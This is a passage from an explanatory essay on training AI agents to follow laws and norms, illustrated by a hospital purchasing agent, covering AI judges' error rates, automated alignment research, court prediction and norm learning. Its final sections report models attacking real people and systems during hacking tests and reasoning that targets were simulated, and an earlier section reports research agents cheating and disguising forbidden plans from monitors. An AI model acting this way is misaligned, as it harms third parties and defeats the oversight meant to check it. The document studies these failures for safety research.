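Early tests on agents' actions gave mixed results. *MACHIAVELLI* found that language models labelled harmful actions in text games more accurately than crowd workers did. In the ToolEmu simulations, GPT-4's safety ratings agreed with people's at a kappa of about 0.48, roughly the same as the agreement between people. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) asked models to spot unsafe behaviour in 569 records of agents at work. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 74% on a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms, and most of the others did little better than chance.

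Agreement figures like these don't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Anthropic reports false alarms and misses separately for auto mode. Adding the second, more careful check cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%. In many of the missed cases, the judge recognised the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

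If an AI judge of purchase orders had the same error rates, the usefulness of its labels would depend on how common violations were among the orders it read.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful orders flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Violations missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Correct "forbidden" labels in 100,000 real orders, 10 of them violations | 9 of about 8,500 | 8 of about 410 |
| Correct "forbidden" labels in 2,000 imagined orders, half of them violations | 934 of 1,019 | 830 of 834 |

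Even with both checks, about 98% of the "forbidden" labels on real orders would be wrong. A penalty model trained on them would mostly learn which lawful orders the judge mislabels. On the imagined orders, fewer than 1 in 200 "forbidden" labels would be wrong. AI judges are therefore especially well suited to labelling hypothetical behaviour, because developers control how many violations it contains. An overseer could recheck the roughly 410 real orders that both checks flag in about seven hours, at a minute each.

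An imperfect AI judge can still be better than a person. Anthropic's AI check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the company's paid testers refused.

### AI agents that repair measurable failures

If a model can score behaviour against written criteria, other models can search for training methods that improve the scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 do this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The paper covers ten failures that public tests already measured, including deception, violating people's privacy, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting a flaw in a goal instead of doing what the user wants.

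Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each test:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another scored zero, so the agents could not score well by specialising in a single test.

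The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

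In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution used around 2,400 examples and reached 65% on a combined measure of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

The project also depended on AI judges that applied written rules to agents' actions. Before each training run, a monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used test data, copied answers from the agent itself or another frontier model, or generated data with a larger model. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight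 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

All this works only where someone has already built a good test. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no such test, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The hospital could build a test for the certificate rule in an afternoon. The norm against asking a small firm for a bid the hospital will never accept would be much harder to test, because the violation depends on the hospital's intention and the emails look the same either way.

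### Mistakes that the judge and the agent share

A judge cannot correct a misunderstanding that it shares with the agent. If both models treat a certificate for examination gloves as also covering surgery, the judge will approve the agent's mistake, and will probably approve it again on a second reading. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as both the researcher and the monitor, so their figure of 2.4% counts only the cheating that the model could detect in its own work.

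In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could undermine automated alignment research even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of tasks that are hard to define and supervise. An AI system's results could contain systematic errors but still convince people and other agents, and developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept the point for open-ended research, but they consider their own setting safer because success is decided by tests fixed in advance rather than by anyone's impression of the work.

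Taking the judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Evidence from outside the models is more useful. For example, the hospital can look up certificates in the regulator's register, or slip orders that its lawyers know are illegal into the judge's queue.

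### Errors repeated at scale

A human overseer's mistakes are partly random, so some cancel out over many labels, but an AI judge may make the same mistake every time. If it checks whether a supplier's certificate is valid on the day of the order instead of the day of delivery, it will approve every order whose certificate expires in between. If suppliers with expiring certificates offer discounts, training will steer the agent towards those orders, much as it led the agent in Road Runner to the corner where the Blocker did not work.

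*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how quickly training against a fixed AI judge stops helping. The researchers trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, using a judge about as capable as the model in training. A much stronger model stood in for the human expert. Within a few hundred training steps, the scores this expert gave stopped rising and began to fall. Even when the researchers stopped training at the peak, the models achieved only 8% of the possible improvement in stories and 39% in research plans.

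Improving the judge's written instructions had limited benefit. Ye and Benton gave the judge a detailed rubric based on the expert's assessments and rewrote it as training went on. This achieved about 35% of the possible improvement in both tasks, but for research plans the original instructions had done just as well. Rewriting the rubric after the first round made little difference.

Retraining the judge worked much better. At regular intervals, the researchers collected the expert's written assessments of the model's latest work and fine-tuned the judge on them. This achieved the full improvement. Training on the expert's scores alone would have needed three times as many expert assessments for stories and ten times as many for research plans. The judge was much less robust when it learned from the expert's scores without the reasoning behind them.

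This weakens the case for having people write the rules and then leave the labelling to models. Experts have to return during training, because the agent's behaviour changes and the judge's old mistakes begin to affect new cases. They still provide far fewer labels than if they did all the judging. But stories and research plans are partly matters of taste, and a judge that only checks whether a file contains a certificate should be harder to mislead.

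### Cases the rules do not cover

No list of rules covers every case. Suppose another hospital offers surplus gloves as a gift, with a certificate made out to the original buyer. The rule's author wrote about suppliers and was probably not thinking of donors. The judge still has to produce a label, and if nobody reviews it, the agent will in effect learn a rule that no person wrote.

Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from legal interpretation, which courts developed for this situation. A judge can reason by analogy from earlier decisions, such as how the hospital treated donated syringes. It can also follow the ordinary meaning of the words, or consider what the rule is for. These methods sometimes give different answers. The ordinary meaning of "gloves for clinical use" may cover gloves for a ward's training session with a dummy, while a judge that considers the rule's purpose,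 protecting patients, may allow them. Developers therefore have to choose a method of interpretation as well as a rule. Kolt and colleagues also caution that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgments that some of these methods require. For the donated gloves, the rule's second sentence is probably the safest guide. Their certificate is in doubt, so the agent should not accept them until a person has decided.

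Another objection concerns who writes the rules. Kolt and colleagues criticise developers' documents as company policies, often written with little public input or scrutiny. Microsoft's consultation, which followed focus groups with members of the public, partly answers this objection, but Microsoft decides which comments to accept. The certificate rule, by contrast, was written by a legislature or regulator, and a court can overrule the hospital's reading of it. An AI judge can apply that rule to a million orders, but its interpretation doesn't bind the regulator or the court.

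## Courts, lawyers and other adjudicators as the source of penalties

Unlike an AI judge, a court or regulator can bind the hospital to its reading of the certificate rule. Developers could therefore train the penalty model on adjudicators' decisions or on predictions of those decisions. Rulings are slow and expensive, and they usually come after someone has acted and someone else has complained. Whether they are still worth using depends on who makes them and how.

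In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples, though it drew couples of other races. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this incident in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, to show why people distrust values that a company has chosen. They argue that law has a better claim to constrain an agent because elected representatives pass it and independent courts can review it. Even if the hospital's finance director dislikes the certificate rule, she cannot object that a software company invented it.

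Law also has a written record. People broadly agree that its sources are constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, while ethics has no comparable list. Kolt and colleagues point out that a developer's specification may illustrate a principle such as fairness with only a few short scenarios, whereas courts have tested legal rules in real disputes and added detail with each decision. Judges also often have to give reasons, which matters for training because Ye and Benton's AI judge was more robust when it learned from an expert's reasoning as well as her scores.

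The legal system also has a procedure for hard cases. If two overseers disagree about whether a certificate for examination gloves covers surgery, the developers have to pick one answer or average them. A court can settle the question, and a higher court can correct the ruling. Private parties can extend this procedure to norms that no statute covers. For example, a purchasing platform could ban sham requests for bids in its contracts and name a panel of arbitrators to enforce the ban.

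### Why the penalty belongs in the agent

The law already punishes a hospital that buys uncertified gloves, and scholars at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 debated whether it is enough to hold organizations like the hospital responsible and let them control their AI agents. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, some participants thought that liability rules adapted from employment or corporate law would give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this because insurers will pay many of the claims. Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risk or reduce it, and they seem to have had little success with this in cybersecurity.

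Liability is weaker still against governments, since immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A human official may also refuse an illegal order because she fears prison or disgrace, but these threats don't deter an agent that simply does what its user wants. The 2025 article therefore treats government as the most urgent case. If the hospital is public, its patients may benefit more from an agent that refuses the order than from the right to sue afterwards.

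### The Counselor

O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as an agent that is loyal to the person or organisation it works for but refuses to break the law for them. They trace the idea to informal posts from 2022, which gave the agent a legal adviser, the Counselor, whose advice works as a penalty on a planned action.

In the earlier example of the donated gloves, the certificate is in the original buyer's name. The agent drafts a plan to accept the gloves, which would save $12,000, and then considers how sure it is that the plan is lawful. It would place a routine order with a certified supplier without consulting the Counselor, but it is unsure about this plan, so it sends the Counselor the plan and the facts.

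The Counselor estimates how likely the hospital would be to lose a legal dispute over the plan and what losing would cost, including any fine or damages. If it estimates a 15% chance of losing and a cost of $60,000, the expected penalty is $9,000, and accepting the gloves is worth only $3,000.

The agent can then accept the gift, decline it or change the plan. Suppose the manufacturer will reissue the certificate in the hospital's name for $500, and the Counselor estimates the revised plan's risk at 1%. The expected penalty falls to $600, and the plan is worth $10,900. The 2022 sketch weights legal risk heavily instead of forbidding it, but an agent that rejects plans above a risk threshold could use the same estimates.

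The Counselor could be a human lawyer at first and a model later. Cost is the main reason to automate it. If the agent handles 100,000 orders and refers one in 100 to a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends half an hour on each, the advice costs $150,000. A model could answer most of these questions and leave the hardest to the lawyer, whose answers would also serve as training labels for the model.

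As with human review, the hospital would also need to send the Counselor a random sample of the orders that the agent considered safe, because the agent won't consult the Counselor when it is confident but wrong.

The imagined dispute is idealised so that everyone knows all the relevant facts and both sides have equally good lawyers. The Counselor ignores matters that do not affect whether the act was lawful, such as which court would hear the case or whether anyone can sue an AI system. It can also assume a specially appointed arbitral panel instead of a real court. These conditions stop the agent from lowering its expected penalty by choosing victims who cannot afford a lawyer, but the agent can still leave facts out of its question.

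### Predicting what a court would decide

In the 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading of the law, because prediction ties its decisions to people with the authority to interpret the law. They warn that an agent's own reading might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and that agents ready to act on such conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order.

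The idea resembles the prediction theory of law, which the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes set out in 1897. It holds that a legal duty is just a prediction that someone who does certain things will suffer for it in court. Many legal philosophers reject the theory as an account of what law is. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that it may still be a reasonable guide for someone who has to act while the law is uncertain.

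However, some accurate predictions of penalties don't show whether an action is legal. Suppose a fair judge would rule against the hospital with probability 0.9 and the penalty is $40,000, so the expected penalty is $36,000. If the agent bribed the judge and reduced the probability to 0.1, the expected penalty would fall to $4,000, but the order would be just as illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore exclude bribery from the prediction, along with intimidating jurors, hiding evidence, lying under oath and obtaining a presidential pardon.

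American courts already make restricted predictions of this kind. When a federal court has to apply state law on a question the state's own courts have not settled, it makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. The federal judge may base this prediction on that court's past decisions, but not on whether the justice with the swing vote is easily bribed.

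Some rules never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of laws that bind the executive branch but that probably nobody can bring before a judge. An agent that predicted only actual rulings would ignore these laws. It could avoid that mistake by predicting idealised adjudication, which is how a fair adjudicator would rule if someone brought the case. But a penalty model would have no rulings on these laws to learn from, so developers would have to use other sources, such as opinions by government lawyers.

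Violations that depend on intent are also harder to judge. Asking a small firm for a bid is innocent unless the hospital has already decided to reject it, and lawyers disagree about what it means for an AI system to intend something. Most participants at the Cambridge workshop preferred to attribute to an AI system whatever intention best explains and predicts its behaviour. An adjudicator who took this approach would need to see more of the agent's behaviour than one email. If the agent had asked the same firm for 50 bids and never placed an order, even when its bid was the lowest, she could reasonably conclude that the requests were a sham.

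If many agents were tied to the same predictions, a single district judge could also change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, even with a mistaken ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs these agents. The United States already uses three-judge panels for some election cases.

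### Learning from court opinions

Published court opinions contain many judgments that someone has already paid for. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, proposed converting them into training data, a method he called reinforcement learning with legal feedback. He tested the first step on fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as trustees and financial advisers to act in their clients' interests.

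Nay began with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty. He selected the 1,000 that discussed it most and had a language model break each one into steps. Each step consisted of a situation, an action and a "legal reward", which recorded whether the court viewed the action positively or negatively or was unsure. The model discarded some opinions as unsuitable, leaving just over 500, with a median of seven steps each.

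He then showed three models the situations and actions and asked them to predict the court's view. He scored only the steps where that view was clearly positive or negative. About half of these were positive, so always giving the same answer would have scored around 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curie, a small model from 2020 | 27% |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003, released in November 2022 | 78% |

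Curie could score below 50% because "unsure" was a possible answer. When text-davinci-003 rated its confidence above 50 out of 100, its accuracy rose to 81%.

The test was probably easier than predicting a ruling in advance. The descriptions came from opinions that judges wrote after reaching a decision, and the wording sometimes revealed the answer. In one of Nay's examples, the action is that a bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the court's view is labeled negative. An agent planning its next step would not describe it as a failure. Several situations in the same example begin with what the plaintiffs alleged, so the labels may mix a court's findings with one side's claims. The best-scoring model had also extracted the labels, and people had not yet checked them.

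All three models are now obsolete, and later ones are much better at legal work. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while OpenAI's o3 later earned several A+ grades. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. A penalty model needs the legal reasoning that these tests measure, but a model can reason well about a case and still predict the wrong judgment.

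Research on what people consider reasonable comes closer to prediction. The proceedings describe a study of negligence, where jurors decide whether someone's failure to take a precaution was unreasonable. Jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, contrary to what most legal scholars recommend. Language models had the same bias, which is an advantage for a model that has to predict jurors' decisions. But in other comparisons, some models' judgments differed from people's.

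Court opinions also have flaws as training data. Judges often leave out part of the reasoning that led to a decision, so a model may learn how they justify rulings but not how they reach them. Law differs between jurisdictions, so a model trained on American opinions could badly mislead a hospital in France.

### Predicting what a community will punish

A purchasing agent makes many decisions that no judge will ever consider. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield views adjudication more broadly, as covering social norms as well as law. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, builds on a theory she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast.

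In this theory, ordinary people do most of the punishing. They criticise an offender, refuse to trade with him or exclude him from the group. This works only if they punish the same behaviour. If only half of a town's suppliers boycott buyers who request sham bids, those buyers can deal with the other half. The group therefore needs a classification institution, which sorts behaviour into what members should and should not punish. It may be a court, a chief, a council of elders or just a shared understanding.

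Hadfield's approach requires agents to have normative competence, the ability to work out which norms and institutions a group actually follows and act accordingly. Before acting, an agent predicts how the relevant institution would classify its plan and how people would respond. It has to make these predictions at the time of the decision because the answers may have changed since training. The agent also helps enforce the norms, for instance by declining to buy from a supplier that ignores court orders. If agents replaced human buyers without doing this, suppliers would have less reason to behave well.

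Agents would need institutions they can consult quickly. Some could be simple databases, such as a register of valid court orders. Others could rule on disputed norms. For example, an association of hospitals could appoint a jury of buyers and suppliers to decide which requests for bids are shams. A model trained on the verdicts would answer most of the agents' questions, and the jury would keep deciding new cases to check the model. The association would have authoritative labels for a norm that no legislature has written down, while paying people to judge only a sample of cases.

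Two experiments have tested parts of this approach. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied groups of agents in computer games where each agent gains by leaving the work to others, but all do better if they cooperate. An agent could show disapproval by zapping another with a beam. Whenever one agent had another within range, every agent received a record

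(i, j, c, z)

where i is the agent that could punish, j is the agent it could punish, c is what i observed, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it did not.

Each agent trained a classifier on these records to predict from c whether the group would disapprove, so the classifier was in effect a penalty model trained on punishments. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever their classifier predicted the group would disapprove of. As a result, patterns that arose by chance early in training grew stronger as more agents copied them and punished exceptions. In two games, the groups developed norms that reduced free-riding and increased the average reward.

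The norms were partly arbitrary, and a group could settle on a norm that was worse than an available alternative. Vinitsky and colleagues regard this as realistic, since human norms can also be inefficient or unfair. For the hospital, a bigger problem is that the method counts every missed chance to punish as approval. If a supplier notices a sham request and says nothing because it needs the business, the classifier learns that sham requests are acceptable. The method also needs somebody to commit violations, although an agent can learn from seeing others punished instead of being punished itself.

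Sarkar and colleagues tested whether a newcomer can identify the authority a group follows. They placed an agent built on GPT-4 in a simulated farming community called Skymeadow and told it to "be a good citizen". One or more chieftains announced which of five fruits everyone should harvest. The other residents followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit.

The newcomer had an extra component, the normative module, that predicted whether the community would criticise each possible action and whether each chieftain would. The module gave each chieftain a weight and adjusted the weights with the Weighted Majority Algorithm. In a standard version of this algorithm, each chieftain's weight starts at 1 and is halved every time that chieftain wrongly predicts the community's reaction, so three wrong predictions would reduce it to 0.125.

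In the first test, the residents ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer with the module still picked some of the apples she recommended when there was only one other resident, but almost stopped when there were five. The same agent without the module kept picking apples, even though the residents criticised it. In the second test, all the residents obeyed the same one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module followed her at least 90% of the time, while the one without it often failed to settle on the right fruit.

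The task was simple, and the researchers ran each version only three times. Residents sometimes named the chieftain whom the newcomer had disobeyed, and clues are rarely that clear in real life. The module also learns whom a group obeys, even if the group should obey someone else. If the hospital's buyers routinely ignored the compliance office and mocked anyone who followed its advice, an agent with this module would learn to ignore the office too. An agent that starts from the law would at least know that the office was applying a statute.

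### Is law easier to learn than what people want?

Some machine learning researchers doubt that law makes alignment easier. Nobody can write a program that defines exactly what is illegal, so a model has to learn the law from text and examples. It then needs the same common sense as it would to understand an ordinary request. A model that can work out what "reasonable care" requires can surely work out that "cut the glove budget" does not mean "leave the surgeons without gloves". On this view, developers should build agents that do what users want, which would also be more useful, and let the police and courts deal with users who want something illegal.

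O'Keefe and colleagues would answer that law has advantages as a target because its sources are well known, its rules are usually clearer than moral principles, and it has a way to resolve disputes. This is a good reply to anyone who proposes to train agents on human values in general. It is less convincing against the modest aim of doing what one user wants, because the agent can ask the user.

Law may be no easier to learn than the finance director's wishes, but an agent that learns only her wishes will break the law whenever she wants it to. If she wants the uncertified gloves, an agent that understands her perfectly will buy them. The objectors rely on the fear of punishment to restrain her, but a capable agent may find illegal savings that are hard to detect, which would give her a reason to supervise it loosely and not ask how it saved the money.

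The objectors also argue that training some agents to follow the law achieves little if agents that don't follow it are for sale. An employer whose chauffeur refuses to speed can hire another, and a hospital could replace a scrupulous agent just as easily. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that lawmakers would have to act, for instance by making developers or users liable for agents that don't follow the law. They also suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks proof of compliance.

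### Missing and unrepresentative rulings

Nay could find 18,000 opinions because people often sue over fiduciary duty. There might be only a handful of rulings on a rule about glove certificates, and there may be none on new kinds of conduct. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people and organisations, and that some actions are harmless at human speed and scale but harmful when AI systems take them. A buyer can phone ten suppliers to compare prices without doing harm, but if thousands of agents each contact every supplier in the country once a minute, the suppliers may be unable to serve anyone. A penalty model would have no past ruling from which to learn whether this was a violation.

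The rulings that exist are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Suppose 1,000 disputes arise over glove certificates. In 900 of them the law is clear, so the parties settle and no judge writes an opinion. The other 100 are close calls that go to court, and buyers lose half of them. A model trained on the opinions would learn a lot about close calls but might never see the most obvious violation, an order with no certificate at all, because sensible lawyers would settle those cases.

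The even split in Nay's data therefore does not show how often fiduciaries break their duties. To correct the probabilities of a model trained on court opinions, developers would need to know the true rate of violations, which disputes people settled, which they dropped, and which violations the victims never noticed. A model may also learn from opinions who gets sued instead of what is illegal. If small foreign suppliers lose more often because they cannot afford good lawyers, the agent may learn to avoid these suppliers.

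Adjudicators could fill some of these gaps by ruling on hypothetical behaviour. Courts generally wait for a real dispute, but arbitrators and lawyers can judge any case a client describes, including obvious violations and conduct that nobody has yet tried. If three arbitrators each charge $400 an hour and spend two hours on a case, a ruling costs $2,400 and 120 rulings cost $288,000. That is about what the hospital would pay expert reviewers to find 120 rare violations among real orders. A hundred hospitals with the same rule could split the cost at $2,880 each.

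### The harms of perfect enforcement

People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators also write some rules more broadly than they expect them to be enforced, because a simple rule is easier to draft and administer. The workshop proceedings cite research on European data protection law, where replacing selective enforcement with automatic monitoring could give force to rules that officials have rarely applied. Agents that never break a rule would have a similar effect. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit while taking someone to hospital in an emergency.

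A fair adjudicator would prevent some of these harms. Many legal systems excuse a person who breaks a rule to avoid something worse, so the Counselor could predict that an emergency order without competing bids would be lawful. But much of the leniency in practice comes from police, regulators and neighbours who decide not to bring a case. Idealised adjudication removes that leniency because it covers violations even when nobody complains. Developers included this feature to stop agents from breaking the law when nobody is watching, and they cannot easily keep it for serious violations while dropping it for trivial ones.

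Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they acknowledge that agents free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. Disobedience also helps legal systems change, as when people break a law to challenge it. For these reasons, the 2025 article does not require agents to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it far more important that an agent never commits murder than that it never jaywalks.

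Developers can account for such differences by adjusting the size of each penalty, but copying fines from statutes would be a mistake. A legislature that expects inspectors to catch one violation in ten may set the fine at ten times the harm, so that breaking the rule is unprofitable on average. If an uncertified batch does $4,000 of harm, the fine would be $40,000. An agent that counted the full fine for every violation would treat the harm as ten times greater than it is, and might leave a ward short of gloves to avoid a small risk of breaking the rule.

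## Whether judgments of hypothetical cases hold in real ones

Arbitrators and overseers can judge purchase orders that nobody has placed, including computer-generated ones. If their judgments also hold for real purchases, developers can avoid most of the cost and danger of labelling.

The optimistic view is that a norm applies to a hypothetical act just as it applies to a real one. The certificate rule forbids the same order whether an overseer is shown it on a screen or a supplier receives it. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt the training, because the simulator may predict events that would never happen, the person judging may hold real and imagined orders to different standards, and the agent may learn the right answer but not act on it.

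### Errors that build up in a simulation

A world model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so later predictions build on any mistake as if it were true. Suppose a supplier would actually deliver gloves on 21 March, but the simulated confirmation gives the date as 12 March. The simulated agent then has no reason to order emergency stock, and the overseer approves a plan that would leave a ward without gloves for more than a week.

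If each simulated reply has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that matters, a plan of n steps stays accurate with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. In the other 63% of 100-step plans, even an overseer who never made a mistake would be judging events that would not have happened. Some of her labels would still be right by luck, since a wrong delivery date doesn't change whether a supplier has a certificate. To make the 100-step plans as accurate as the 10-step ones, the developers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.1% per step.

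Rahtz and colleagues reduced the problem in their 3D arena by training the world model to predict several steps ahead. Their agent also carried out only the first 50 steps of each 100-step plan before observing the real arena and planning again. New observations can correct the agent's course, but not a label that someone has already given to an imagined clip. The hospital can limit this problem by starting each imagined case from real records, such as today's stock and quotes, and asking the overseer about only the next few steps. This would work for certificates but not for split purchases, which an overseer can recognise only from a long series of orders.

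### Whether people judge real cases differently

In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, in which students rated other people's decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better if the patient lived than if he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Students who were asked about this said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

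Outcome bias matters for overseers because they too judge somebody else's decision, but it mainly distorts labels on real behaviour. Suppose the hospital placed two identical orders last year, and a patient caught an infection after one of them. An overseer who knows this may mark that order as forbidden and the other as allowed. The penalty model then receives two different labels for the same plan, with nothing in the plan to explain the difference. The agent will not know the outcome when it chooses, so a judgment from an overseer who doesn't know it either is a better guide.

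Developers lose this advantage if a simulated transcript continues to the infection, so they should stop it at the moment of decision and ask for the label there. When a norm's penalty depends on the result, they can ask about each possible result separately and weight the answers by probability. Labels collected in advance may still be more lenient than the verdict of a regulator who investigates after a patient has been harmed.

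*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared imagined choices with real ones. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. The five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. About 84% pressed the button, while about 66% of a separate group that only imagined the situation said they would. The participants facing real mice had answered other hypothetical dilemmas beforehand. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, but did partly predict how they felt about the decision.

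This result is weaker evidence about overseers than it may seem, because Bostyn and colleagues measured what people did themselves, with live animals in front of them, whereas an overseer decides whether someone else's plan is acceptable. A real order and an imagined one may look the same on her screen and differ mainly in what happens after she answers. If she blocks a real order, surgeons may have to postpone operations, while blocking an imagined one has no such effect. She may therefore be stricter with imagined orders, much as people who imagined the mice were twice as likely as those who faced real ones to refuse to shock the single mouse. But low stakes can also make people careless, which may be why the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. These two effects may not cancel out, so developers have to measure the difference for their own overseers.

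### Agents that give one answer and do another

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer networks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to find a piece of hidden data on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

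During the attack, the model described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were simulated, evidence that they were real people should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

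After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit ban had far more effect than the facts that made the attack wrong. This is a serious problem for norm learning, because an agent that stops only when someone forbids a particular act has not learned to apply the norm for itself.

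The six other models in this experiment came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. However, the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack also included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated were clearly invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would let the model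 continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it results from training that favours completing tasks, though they had no access to details of the training.

### Models that thought the internet was simulated

Anthropic found a similar pattern in four incidents of its own. In a September 2026 assessment, it describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

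The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during this run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet, but it rarely did so while trying to complete a task.

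The researchers asked another of the models, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, whether it would still take its next step if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A model that sincerely believed its target was fake could give that answer and continue without contradicting itself. But this model's reading of the evidence was biased. It treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real system while it was debating whether the target was real, and a separate copy that saw the same observations out of context treated 66% of them that way.

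Mythos 5 acted differently when given unambiguous information. When the researchers inserted a line stating that a server was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Weaker hints, such as details from real security certificates, made it much more likely to write that the target might be real, at one point raising the share from about 11% to 88%, but they did not significantly reduce its attacks.

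The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This may partly explain why AISI's edits, which were in a summary of earlier work, had so little effect. It is also a reason for the hospital to repeat the certificate rule whenever the agent is about to place an order, instead of relying on instructions from the start of the day.

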